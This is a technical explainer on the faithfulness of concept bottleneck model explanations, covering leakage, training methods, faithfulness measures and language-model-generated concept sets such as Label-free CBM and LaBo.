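# Whether concept-based explanations are faithful when a language model generates the concepts

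## How a concept bottleneck model turns concept scores into reasons

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that makes predictions in two stages. It first scores an input on a list of named concepts, such as "red beak" for a photograph of a bird or "complains about price" for a restaurant review. These scores form a narrow layer, and the model computes its prediction from them alone, so a user can read them as the reasons for the decision. An ordinary image classifier, by contrast, goes from pixels to label through thousands of internal numbers that have no names.

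*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name. Older systems for recognising faces and animals had also used named attributes as an intermediate step, but networks trained directly from input to label became more accurate. Koh and colleagues revived the idea on two tasks. The first was grading the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second was identifying 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, using CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs that has since become a standard test. For both tasks, people had chosen the concepts beforehand and labelled the training data with them.

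### From input to prediction

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, set out the common version of the model, which has three steps. A backbone, usually a network that someone has already trained on a large collection of images, turns the input x into a list of numbers called features:

z = φ(x)

A concept layer turns the features into concept scores, one for each concept in the concept set. Each score is a weighted sum of the features:

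s = Az

The head, which is the last layer, turns the scores into one output per class:

u = Ws + b

The matrix W has a row for each class and a column for each concept, and b contains a constant for each class. The class with the largest output is the prediction. The softmax function converts the outputs into probabilities. Names first appear at the second step. The row of A labeled "red head" is a set of weights on unnamed features, and training has to make it respond to red heads.

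Because the head is linear, each output is a sum, and anyone can take the sum apart. The contribution of concept i to class j is the concept's score multiplied by its weight in the head:

contribution = sᵢ × wⱼᵢ

Users usually see the largest contributions as a bar chart beside the prediction. The output of a more complex head is not a sum of one term per concept, so it can't be split into contributions this way. Koh and colleagues used a linear head for birds but a small three-layer network for x-rays.

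Two further choices affect what a user sees. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) rescales every score to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training data, so 0 stands for an average image and a negative score means less of the concept than average. A negative score times a negative weight gives a positive contribution, so the absence of a concept can be a reason in favour of a class, which the paper's charts mark with the word "NOT". In its example of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributes most, and the lack of "a rosy breast" also adds to the model's confidence. The paper also makes the final layer sparse by using a penalty during training that pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. Each class keeps only 25 to 35 non-zero weights, although the bird model has 211 concepts and the model for ImageNet, a collection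 of photographs in a thousand categories, has 4,505.

### A worked example

In this example, a model with four concepts and two classes classifies a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker. The numbers below are invented, and the constants b are zero.

| Concept | Score | Weight for woodpecker | Contribution to woodpecker | Weight for cardinal | Contribution to cardinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red head | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
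| white belly | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| pointed crest | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| cone-shaped bill | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Total | | | 3.2 | | −0.7 |

The model predicts "woodpecker" with about 98% probability. The explanation would list red head (+1.6), white belly (+0.9), NOT pointed crest (+0.5) and NOT cone-shaped bill (+0.2).

Even in this simple case, a chart of contributions to the winning class shows what raised that class's score, but not why the model chose it over the cardinal. "Red head" tops the chart, but it raises the cardinal's score almost as much, so it accounts for only 0.4 of the 3.9 points that separate the two classes. The white belly accounts for 1.5 and the missing crest for 1.4.

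### Three ways of training

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of fitting the part that produces the concept scores and the part that turns them into a label.

In independent training, the two parts are trained separately and connected only when the model is used. The concept part learns to match the human concept labels, and the head learns to predict the class from those same labels, which give the true concept values. The head therefore learns a rule about actual red heads and white bellies. This method requires someone to supply true concept values for the training data.

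In sequential training, the designer first trains the concept part as before, then freezes it and trains the head on the scores it produces, including any errors. The head can adapt to those errors, for example by giving less weight to a concept that the model detects badly.

In joint training both parts learn at once, and the designer minimises a weighted sum:

label error + λ × concept error

A large λ keeps the scores close to the concept labels. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with names attached to its middle layer. Because the prediction error also trains the concept part, joint training can move the scores away from the concepts they are named after whenever that helps the prediction. This helped on the bird task, where the joint model got 19.9% of species wrong, compared with 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential model and 17.5% for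 an ordinary network. The same freedom also encourages leakage, in which a concept score contains information that the concept's true value does not.

Systems that don't use human concept labels mostly train sequentially. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, describe this as the usual arrangement among the models they tested. These systems can't use independent training in its original sense because it requires human concept labels.

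### What makes the explanation faithful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often conflate the two and that doing so is dangerous. They also warned against trusting a model merely because its makers call it inherently interpretable, which they treat as a claim that needs testing. That warning applies to CBMs. Readers can inspect the arithmetic of the head, but the explanation also implies that nothing else entered the decision, that the names are right and that the listed concepts were the ones that mattered. A faithful explanation from a CBM therefore has to meet three requirements, here called use, meaning and coverage.

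The use condition requires that the head draw only on the concept scores. A plain CBM meets it by construction, but many designers add a side channel, a direct route from the input to the head, to recover accuracy that the concepts alone don't provide. Suppose the woodpecker model's head has a fifth, unnamed input that adds 5.0 to "woodpecker" on this photograph. The four concept scores are still correct, and their contributions alone would still give the right species. Yet if a user reversed the sign of all four scores, the total would be 1.8 for "woodpecker" and 0.7 for "cardinal", so the model would still predict "woodpecker".

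Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe the extreme case, in which a single extra neuron carries the class label and a linear head copies it. Every weight in that head can be inspected, but the concepts do not affect the prediction. To measure the problem, they replace the side channel with a value that does not depend on the input and count how often the prediction stays the same. Their score detects reliance on the side channel only when that reliance changes the prediction. For the woodpecker photograph above, the prediction would stay the same because the concepts and the side channel happen to agree, so a high score does not rule out problems when a user changes concept values.

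Meaning requires each score to measure the concept it is named after. Suppose the "white belly" score instead rises when the photo contains tree bark, which is common behind woodpeckers and rare behind cardinals. One of the stated reasons is then false, even though the head uses only the four scores, their contributions add up to the whole output, and the predicted species is right. The score would drop if the same bird sat on a garden feeder. Debole and colleagues illustrate the same fault with a model that wrongly detects a "necktie" in photographs of celebrities and uses it to tell men from women.

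Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, formalize this requirement by defining a concept layer as faithful if it minimizes the expected gap between its scores and the true concept values on the task's images. The ideal score is the expected value of the concept given the image, which for a yes-or-no concept is the probability that it is present. Label accuracy does not test this, because a trained head can learn to work with wrong scores. They therefore replaced the trained head with an oracle head, which applies the correct rule from true concepts to classes. In a test on synthetic images of coloured and textured shapes, they trained the concept layer on pictures that looked quite different from the task's images. The model's own head classified every image correctly, while the oracle head, using the same scores, classified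 21% correctly. Chance was about 3%, so the scores held some of the intended meaning, but far less than the perfect accuracy suggested.

Coverage requires that the concepts shown account for the decision. Suppose the woodpecker model has 150 more concepts, all accurate, and each adds 0.03 to the score for "cardinal" on this photograph. Together they add 4.5, which raises "cardinal" to 3.8, above the 3.2 for "woodpecker", so the model gets the bird wrong. A screen with room for four concepts would show "red head" as the main reason for "cardinal", next to three concepts that count against it. The 150 concepts that changed the decision would not appear, since each contributes too little.

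Srivastava and colleagues took models trained on CUB, kept only the five largest weights for each class, and counted how many predictions changed. For the label-free model of Oikarinen and colleagues, 49% changed. For LaBo and LM4CV, two other systems that use concepts from a language model, the figures were 81% and 98%. Only 0.12% of their own model's predictions changed, but that was close to guaranteed because they had trained it to use an average of five concepts per class. The test is also a little harsher than a bar chart of the top five concepts, because it keeps the same five for every image of a class, while the chart shows the largest contributions for each image.

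*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) selects concepts separately for each image and reports a much better result. Using only the top five contributions gave the same accuracy on CUB as using all of them, 76.46%. Some individual decisions may still have changed, since new errors can be offset by new correct answers. Still, the contrast suggests that poor coverage is a property of particular systems and displays, and that designers can improve it.

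An explanation can meet each of the three requirements to a greater or lesser degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that strictly faithful explanations would never exist for complex models, and asked for measures of how faithful an explanation is, which might differ between tasks or kinds of input. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) found such variation in medical images by altering the parts of an image that bear on a concept and checking whether the concept's score changed. It compared two ways of detecting concepts. The one built on image segmentation did better for lesions in several datasets, while the one built on a vision-language model (a model trained on images and text together) was more consistent for blood vessels.

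### Plausible reasons and the people who act on them

People cannot establish that an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who already understood the model would not need the explanation, so human judgments of its quality measure plausibility. By that standard, even a large crowdsourced evaluation, such as the one Oikarinen and colleagues ran, cannot show whether explanations are faithful. The difference between plausibility and faithfulness matters more when a language model supplies the concepts. The model tends to list what a person would say about a woodpecker, for example, so the list seems plausible whether or not the concept scores measure those features. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) raises a similar worry about explanations that language models write themselves, whose fluency can hide a reliance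 on spurious correlations.

In medicine, finance and law, people have to use such explanations to check or overrule decisions. The radiologist in Koh and colleagues' example notices that what the model scored as a bone spur is an artefact of the image, so she changes the score and lets the model recompute the grade, which is called an intervention. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) adds that she might also enter a finding of her own before the model processes the image. Either way, she relies on the score labelled "bone spur" to represent bone spurs. If it represents something else, her correction changes a quantity she knows nothing about, and she cannot tell this from a convincing display. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending together with its explanation. They think a plausible but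 unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. Oikarinen and colleagues themselves advise using labelled concepts, where they exist, for specialised data such as medical images.

### Choosing concepts and scoring them

Experts choose a fixed concept set before training, and in the original design people also label examples for each concept. In a generated set, a language model writes the concepts, usually from the names of the classes. Oikarinen and colleagues, for instance, asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class. They then used CLIP, a vision-language model that rates how well an image and a phrase match, to judge which images showed those features.

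Building a CBM involves deciding which concepts to use and what they mean, and learning to detect those concepts in the data. A model can replace people in either task. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on CBMs, calls the first task concept semantics and the second concept grounding, and notes that earlier work had mostly left the distinction implicit. Most systems name the concepts first and then learn to detect them, but some find recurring patterns in the data first and name them afterwards.

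A language model may propose a sensible list of concepts that the scoring model then applies badly. Even good scoring cannot fix a list that omits the one feature separating two species, or that includes something no photograph can show, such as the "loud music" that Srivastava and colleagues found among the concepts of an image classifier.

Evidence about generated concepts therefore depends on which task a study gave to a model. Debole and colleagues gave every system they tested the experts' own list of concepts and used vision-language models only for scoring. Even with this list, the models' surrogate labels, which replace a human annotator's, differed noticeably from the expert annotations on some tasks.

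## What expert-fixed concepts guarantee, and on what conditions

A CBM's explanations are most likely to be faithful in the original setting, where experts choose the concepts and people label the data. Koh and colleagues' 2020 results come from that setting, but they mostly concern accuracy.

### The original experiments

For the x-ray task, Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of patients at risk of knee arthritis. Radiologists had graded each knee, on a scale the paper reduces to four levels from 0 to 3, and had rated the ten concepts for each image. The joint and sequential models had a root mean square error, roughly the size of a typical miss, of 0.418 grades. The error was 0.435 for the independent model and 0.441 for an ordinary network. Predicting through the concepts therefore did not reduce accuracy on this task, though it did on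 the bird task.

The concept scores were also fairly accurate. The bird models got about 3% of the attributes wrong, compared with 9% when Koh and colleagues predicted the attributes by fitting a linear classifier to an ordinary network's internal features. Concept labels also reduced the amount of training data needed on the x-ray task, where the sequential model matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the training set.

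The paper sketches why this can happen, using a simplified linear setting with d input variables and k concepts. It compares how far each model falls short of the best possible error as the training set grows:

shortfall of independent CBM ÷ shortfall of ordinary model ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) ÷ (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here σ_Y² is the noise in the label and σ_C² the noise in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input variables and concepts a tenth as noisy as the label, the ratio is at most 0.1. Concepts therefore help most when there are few of them and they are cleanly labelled.

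Koh and colleagues then simulated an expert correcting the model by replacing predicted concept values with true ones. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several groups to get a large gain. The independent x-ray model had the lowest error once all ten concepts were correct, because its head had learned from true values. The error of one control model, a joint x-ray model trained with a very small λ, rose slightly when it received the true concepts.

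A last experiment tested whether concepts protect a model from misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted birds from photographs onto new backgrounds. They paired each species with one type of background in training and reshuffled the pairings for the test. The ordinary network got the species wrong 62.7% of the time, against 48% to 50% for the CBMs. Several species share each attribute, so the attribute appears on many backgrounds and the model is less likely to associate it with any one of them. Koh and colleagues did not expect every set of concepts to give this protection.

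### The conditional guarantee

None of these numbers shows that an explanation is faithful. The design does, however, support an argument for faithfulness under three conditions:

- every score equals the true value of its concept;
- the head learned its weights from true concept values;
- the concept set is complete, meaning that it holds all the information in the input that is relevant to the label.

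A plain CBM meets the use requirement by construction. If its concept scores are exact, it also meets the meaning requirement. Training on true concept values extends this to the weights, because the weight on "red head" then depends on how red heads relate to species, not on a detector's quirks. If the concept set is also complete, no unnamed feature of the image adds information about the label, so a display that lists every contribution accounts for the decision and meets the coverage requirement.

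Completeness has an exact form. The mutual information I(A; B) is the average reduction in uncertainty about B that comes from learning A. It is usually measured in bits, and it is zero when A and B are independent. With X for the input, Y for the label and C for the true concept values, a concept set is complete when

I(Y; X | C) = 0

Anyone who already knows the concepts then learns nothing more about the label from the image. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn this into a score between 0 and 1:

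completeness = I(Y; C) ÷ I(Y; C, X)

If the scores are not exact, a concept's score does not mean what its name says, as with the "white belly" score that responds to tree bark. Training the head on predicted scores would do no harm if they were exact, because they would equal the true values. But if the scores contain errors or fine gradations, the head can use those too, and the contribution of "red head" then partly reflects something other than red heads.

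An incomplete concept set threatens faithfulness less directly. A model with exact scores and a head trained on true values stays faithful even if half the useful concepts are missing, because it still predicts only from the concepts it has, though less accurately. The risk comes from how designers recover the lost accuracy. If they add a side channel, the use requirement fails. If they train the scores to help predict the label, the scores for listed concepts can carry the missing information, and coverage fails because the feature that determined the prediction is not on the list. Espinosa Zarlenga regards incomplete sets as normal in practice and argues that some of this extra information is worth tolerating.

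Exact scores are also impossible for at least some images. If a photograph doesn't show a bird's belly, no model can read the belly's colour from it, so the best available score is a probability.

### What human labels add when the conditions fail

Koh and colleagues state the main condition, which is that corrections make sense only to the extent that the scores match the true concepts. With human labels, a designer can estimate that match on images held back from training. But as the paper mentions in a footnote, if those images share the misleading patterns of the training images, a model that relies on those patterns will still appear accurate.

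Human labels are also needed to tell whether a model's errors come from a poor list of concepts or from poor detection of them. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found that the three kinds of CBM had errors between 0.42 and 0.44 when they used predicted scores for the ten x-ray concepts. A head given the true values of all ten had an error of 0.16. The experts' list was therefore good, and most of the error came from detecting the concepts.

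The labels also have limits. The bird attributes came from noisy annotations, which Koh and colleagues cleaned by majority vote within each species. If most crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph received it, so a photograph can have a "correct" label for a part it does not show. In the x-ray data, the concept values used for corrections mostly came from a single radiologist rather than a consensus. Even so, the labels provide a standard outside the model, which researchers needed to discover the problem that now dominates work on CBMs.

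### How one concept came to do the work of ten

Margeloiu and colleagues trained x-ray models with a single concept in the bottleneck, once for each of the ten concepts. One clinical variable contains only part of the information about the severity of arthritis, so accuracy should have dropped sharply. They compared each model with one that received the true value of the same concept.

Predicting the grade from the true value of a single concept gave an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Using the joint model's score for a single concept instead gave an error between 0.44 and 0.50. In the most extreme case, the concept's true value gave an error of 0.80 and the joint model's score for it gave 0.44, close to the 0.42 that the model reached with all ten concepts. A score that measured only that clinical variable could not have predicted the grade this well, so the joint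 model had put other information about the grade into the score.

Margeloiu and colleagues judged the sequential and independent models similar to the yardstick, and concluded that independent training might be the only safe method. Their own figures suggest some trouble for sequential training, because the sequential models had a lower error than the yardstick on nine concepts and tied with it on the tenth.

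The extra information also distorted how important the concepts appeared. On the bird data, the team compared each concept's importance to a model with its importance when the head received true concept values. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the sequential model scored 0.47 and the joint model 0.24.

### How a score carries more than its concept

A concept score is usually a probability or another continuous number, while the concept itself is often yes or no, so the score can encode extra information. Havasi and colleagues illustrate this with cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail. In a version of their example with invented numbers, a head computes a score for "cat" using a weight of 100 on fur and −100 on tail, and a negative total means "dog".

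| Photograph | Fur score | Tail score | Fur contribution | Tail contribution | Total for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.60 | 0.55 | 60 | −55 | 5 |
| Dog | 0.55 | 0.60 | 55 | −60 | −5 |
| Either, scores rounded | 1 | 1 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

All the original scores are above 0.5, so each correctly marks its concept as present. The two concepts cannot distinguish cats from dogs, yet the model does so with about 99% confidence by using score differences of 0.05, which no user would think to read. Rounding the scores removes these differences and reduces the model's accuracy to chance. The explanation for the cat would be that it has fur despite having a tail, which makes no sense as a reason because dogs have both. If a user confirms that the dog has fur and sets that score to 1, the total becomes 100 − 60 = 40, and the model classifies the dog as a cat even though the correction was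 accurate.

Even accurate probabilities can carry information about the species. If photographs of cats tend to show the coat a little more clearly than photographs of dogs, a well-calibrated detector should give cats a higher fur score, because that score is the best available estimate of the concept.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that this happens without joint training. They took images of handwritten digits, removed all the fours and fives, and trained a model to classify the remaining digits as odd or even. The only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both were false for every image, so they held no information and a head using them should have been right half the time. After sequential training, the head was right 69% of the time.

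This happens because a network's probability for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary around fours. Images that are clearly not fours still lie at different distances from it, and those distances reflect the overall arrangement of the data, which a head can learn to use. In the digit images, a single number summarising the main direction of variation was enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time, and the "is a 4" score followed that number closely.

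How much extra information the scores carry depends on details unrelated to the concepts. In another of their experiments, with two-dimensional artificial data, the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy, while the scores predicted it with 95.9%. Passing the scores through a function that squeezes them between 0 and 1 lowered their accuracy to 89.5%. Label accuracy therefore partly reflected the choice of function, so a high figure would not have proved that the concepts were well chosen.

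### Missing concepts make it worse

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested an incomplete concept set on a toy problem. Three independent quantities are each positive half the time, and the label is "yes" if at least two are positive. The bottleneck has concepts for only two of them. Half the time these two disagree, so the label depends on the third and a model can only guess. The best possible accuracy from the two true concepts is 75%. The AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, is 0.875.

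The jointly trained CBM reached an AUC of 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also encoded part of the missing third concept and predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75 (0.5 is chance). A user reading the explanation would see only two concepts, although the third determined the outcome in half the cases.

The obvious repairs did not work. The team added an unnamed third slot to the bottleneck to capture the missing concept, but it did not do so reliably, and in some runs it captured information about the two named concepts instead. Even with all three concepts named and labelled, each score predicted the other two with an AUC above 0.6, so a complete set of concepts was not enough to keep them separate in a jointly trained model. The team also tested concept whitening, which forces the concept dimensions to be uncorrelated. They could still recover each concept from dimensions meant for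 others, which is possible because uncorrelated quantities can carry information about each other.

### Defining and measuring leakage

This extra information is leakage, of which Espinosa Zarlenga sets out two forms. With Cᵢ for the true value of concept i and Ĉᵢ for the model's score, there is concept-task leakage when the score carries more information about the label than the true concept does:

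I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

There is inter-concept leakage when the score carries more information about another concept j than the true concept does:

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

In the example of cats and dogs, every animal has fur, so the true concept carries no information about the species. If half the photographs show cats, the fur score carries one bit of information about the species, which is enough to identify it. The toy problem with three quantities shows inter-concept leakage, because the true concepts are independent but each score partly predicts the missing one.

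Both definitions compare the score with the true concept, so both need true concept labels. If a model has supplied surrogate labels instead, the same formulas measure only how far the scores go beyond those labels, which may themselves be faulty.

The comparison can also miss leakage. A poor detector may lose some information about its concept and pick up other information about the label, and the two changes can cancel out. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by asking what the scores add for someone who already knows the true concepts:

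leakage = I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

H stands for the uncertainty that remains about the label. By the rules of mutual information, the two approaches are related as follows:

I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y) = I(Y; Ĉ | C) − I(Y; C | Ĉ)

The left side is the simple comparison, and the right side is the leakage minus the information the scores have lost. The left side can therefore be zero even when the leakage and the loss are both large.

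To estimate their measure, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores together, then compare the two classifiers' uncertainty. They tested this mainly on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. The estimates generally tracked the true amount of leakage, but they depended on the type of classifier and were sometimes negative, which true leakage cannot be. The measure is therefore better suited to comparing models than to certifying that a model has no leakage.

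### Looking at the wrong part of the bird

A model's concept scores can match every label and still depend on the wrong evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for the concepts in their bird models. These maps highlight the pixels that most affect an output. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. Independent training, which had done well in the one-concept test, did not help.

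*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found similar results. Concepts with similar predicted values often had similar maps, even when they described different body parts, and the models could predict bill length without relying on a visible bill. According to the paper, a single map can mislead users because it may seem to highlight the right region until they see the same region highlighted for other concepts.

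A plausible explanation is that the bird labels were set by majority vote, which gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels. A network that recognises the species can therefore get the bill length right without using the part of the image that shows the bill. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) accordingly cautions against concluding that CBMs in general cannot use the right evidence before they are tested on data labelled image by image. Margeloiu and colleagues cautioned that existing saliency methods may not suit this kind of model. For both reasons, the saliency maps are weaker evidence than the one-concept test, which did not depend on them and used x-rays with labels for each image.

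### Passing on only yes or no

If the code is in the decimals of the concept values, an obvious remedy is to remove the decimals. Havasi and colleagues studied "hard" CBMs, whose head accepts only zeros and ones and is trained on the true concept values. To classify a new image, the model samples many sets of zeros and ones from its concept probabilities, runs the head on each set and averages the results. The probabilities still affect the outcome, but the head could not learn a code based on them because it was not trained on them.

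The team compared hard and soft models on birds and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. The hospital task was to predict a warning score from 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", which the team had derived from the patients' vital signs. The team counted a concept prediction as correct only if the model got every concept right. This test is strict, since a model with an independent 3% chance of error on each of 112 bird attributes would pass it only about 3% of the time.

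The soft joint model, with the λ that Koh and colleagues had used for birds, got all the concepts right for 0.1% of the photographs but still named the species correctly for 82.1%. A plain hard model got all the concepts right for 68.0% and the species for 79.5%. It predicted each concept separately, so it could give some probability to impossible combinations such as fur with scales. Havasi and colleagues therefore built a version that predicts the concepts one after another, taking earlier answers into account. It got all the concepts right for 81.4% of the photographs and the species for 81.7%, nearly matching the leaking soft joint model on species. Correcting its concepts also improved its predictions, whereas correcting the soft joint models' concepts made their predictions worse.

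The comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the decimals, because on birds the hard models also trained for more rounds than the soft ones and had a two-layer head instead of a linear one. The two-layer head may account for some of the accuracy. Its output also does not split into one contribution per concept, which makes the explanation harder for a user to read, despite the gain in meaning.

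When the concept set is incomplete, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts, which recovers the accuracy that the soft models had gained through leakage. The model can also predict without the side channel when a user needs a full explanation. When the model uses the channel, the explanation is partial, but the missing part is kept separate from the named concepts, and a designer can measure how much the model relies on it.

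Hard concepts reduce leakage but don't rule it out. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even arbitrary yes-or-no concepts can carry much information about the data when there are enough of them. Another approach keeps soft (decimal) scores and tries to remove the leaked information. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues report in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* that Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off, can do this.

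### Why the usual training objective allows leakage

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace these failures to the training objective. The concept error is low whenever the true concept can be recovered from the score. Training therefore maximises I(Zⱼ; Cⱼ), the mutual information between the concept Cⱼ and its score Zⱼ before any conversion to a probability. The objective pushes the score to contain its concept but does not penalise it for containing other information. In the worst case, a score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective perfectly, because the layer limits only the number of scores, and a single real number can hold a lot of information.

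Their remedy, the minimal CBM, adds a penalty on everything in the score that the concept does not explain:

I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ)

If this quantity is zero, two images with the same true concept value give the same distribution of scores, whatever else they show. For yes-or-no concepts, the penalty is the squared distance between the model's score and a fixed target, which is 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". Training also adds random noise to the scores, which hides small differences. In the example above, cats and dogs both have fur, so the penalty would pull their fur scores to the same value and the code would disappear. A setting called γ controls how much the penalty counts.

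To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues left some known image features off the concept list. They then measured how much the scores helped a separate classifier recover those features, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. The table gives the share of uncertainty about the task-related hidden features that the scores removed. Results for the minimal CBM use its strictest setting.

| Dataset | Hidden information, usual CBM | Hidden information, minimal CBM | Label accuracy, usual CBM | Label accuracy, minimal CBM |
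|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (a robot arm with objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (rendered shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The method worked completely on the two artificial datasets, and accuracy fell. On MPI3D, the usual CBM identified nearly every object although its named concepts supported only about 25% accuracy, so roughly three quarters of its correct answers depended on information that no explanation would have mentioned. The usual CBMs also kept hidden features irrelevant to the task, and the minimal CBM removed these at every setting.

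Concept accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8% on birds. User corrections became more reliable on CIFAR-10 and CUB, where correcting many concepts could increase the usual CBM's error.

The results on photographs are more modest. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult for highly varied images, and suggest that it depends on the backbone's capacity. The smallest relative improvement was on CIFAR-10, the only one of the five datasets whose concepts came from a language model. For it, Almudévar and colleagues used 64 attributes from the list that Oikarinen and colleagues generated with GPT-3. One dataset is not enough to establish that the origin of the concepts was the reason. But the method needs a concept label for every training image, because the label sets the target that the score must match. If the label is wrong, the penalty ties the score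 more tightly to the error.

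## How a language model proposes the concepts, and what the list gets wrong

The 64 CIFAR-10 attributes that Almudévar and colleagues used came from Label-free CBM, a procedure that Oikarinen and colleagues published in 2023. Later methods for generating concept sets followed its approach, and parts of it are still in use. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, reuses its three prompts and its threshold for duplicates.

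### Three prompts and five filters

For each class in a dataset, Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for three lists: the most important features for recognising the class, the things most commonly seen around it, and broader categories it belongs to. Each prompt began with two worked examples to show the format. For "scuba diver", the first prompt returned features such as "flippers" and "a diving tank". The team ran every prompt twice and merged the answers, because GPT-3's output varies from run to run. They used no experts or images at this stage.

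Five filters then shortened the list. Two use cosine similarity, which measures how close two phrases are after a text encoder turns each into a list of numbers. The table shows one run for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. GPT-3 proposed 177 concepts, and the filters kept 142.

| Filter | Deletes a concept when | Deleted | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | 3 | "feline features (e.g., whiskers, ears)" |
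| Class names | its similarity to a class name exceeds 0.85 | 10 | "a cat", "vehicle", "truck driver" |
| Duplicates | its similarity to another concept exceeds 0.9 | 10 | "4 wheels", "the ocean" |
| Presence in the data | CLIP's average score on its five best-matching images is below a cut-off | 7 | "legs", "passengers", "a mechanic" |
| Learnability | the trained concept score matches CLIP's scores too poorly (below 0.45) | 5 | "a wheel", "a bed", "a coffee mug" |

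The fourth filter is meant to remove concepts that the training images do not show, but it removed "legs" from the concept list for a dataset full of horses, deer and dogs. The filter measures how strongly CLIP responds to a phrase, and CLIP responds weakly to images this small.

The final concept sets grow with the number of classes. The published models used 128 concepts for CIFAR-10, 824 for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 and 2,202 for Places365, a scene dataset. The bird model had only 211 concepts because the team used just the first prompt for it.

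The filters make the explanations easier to read and barely change accuracy. A CIFAR-10 model classified 86.56% of images correctly without filters and 86.26% with all five. In the unfiltered model, the three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car". With the filters on, "four wheels" and "a steering wheel" replaced them, which Oikarinen and colleagues consider a reasonable decision rule. This rule is more plausible, but the "steering wheel" score may well measure something else, because CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 pixels wide and a steering wheel is hard to make out in most of them.

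### Selecting from 500 sentences per class

LaBo, the system that Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) describe in *Language in a Bottle*, starts with far more material and chooses from it by a formula. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class in answer to five prompts, such as a request to describe its colour or shape. This costs about 20 cents per class. A smaller language model cuts the sentences into short phrases, and a string search removes class names. For each class y, the system then picks a subset C of the candidates S that makes the following quantity large:

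F(C) = α × Σ D(c) + β × Σ max φ(s, c)

The first sum runs over the chosen concepts and rewards those that CLIP associates with few classes. To compute D(c), the system averages the concept's CLIP scores over each class's training images and rescales these averages into shares p that add up to 1. Then D(c) = Σ p log p. A concept split evenly between two classes gets −0.69, while one split 90 to 10 gets a higher score of −0.33.

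The second sum rewards variety. For every candidate s, it adds the similarity φ between s and the closest chosen concept, so a subset full of near-synonyms scores low. Yang and colleagues call this sum "coverage", but it doesn't measure whether an explanation accounts for a decision. An algorithm adds concepts one at a time, each time choosing the one that raises F most, and usually stops at 50 per class. For the 200 bird species, that makes 10,000 concepts, compared with 112 on the experts' list.

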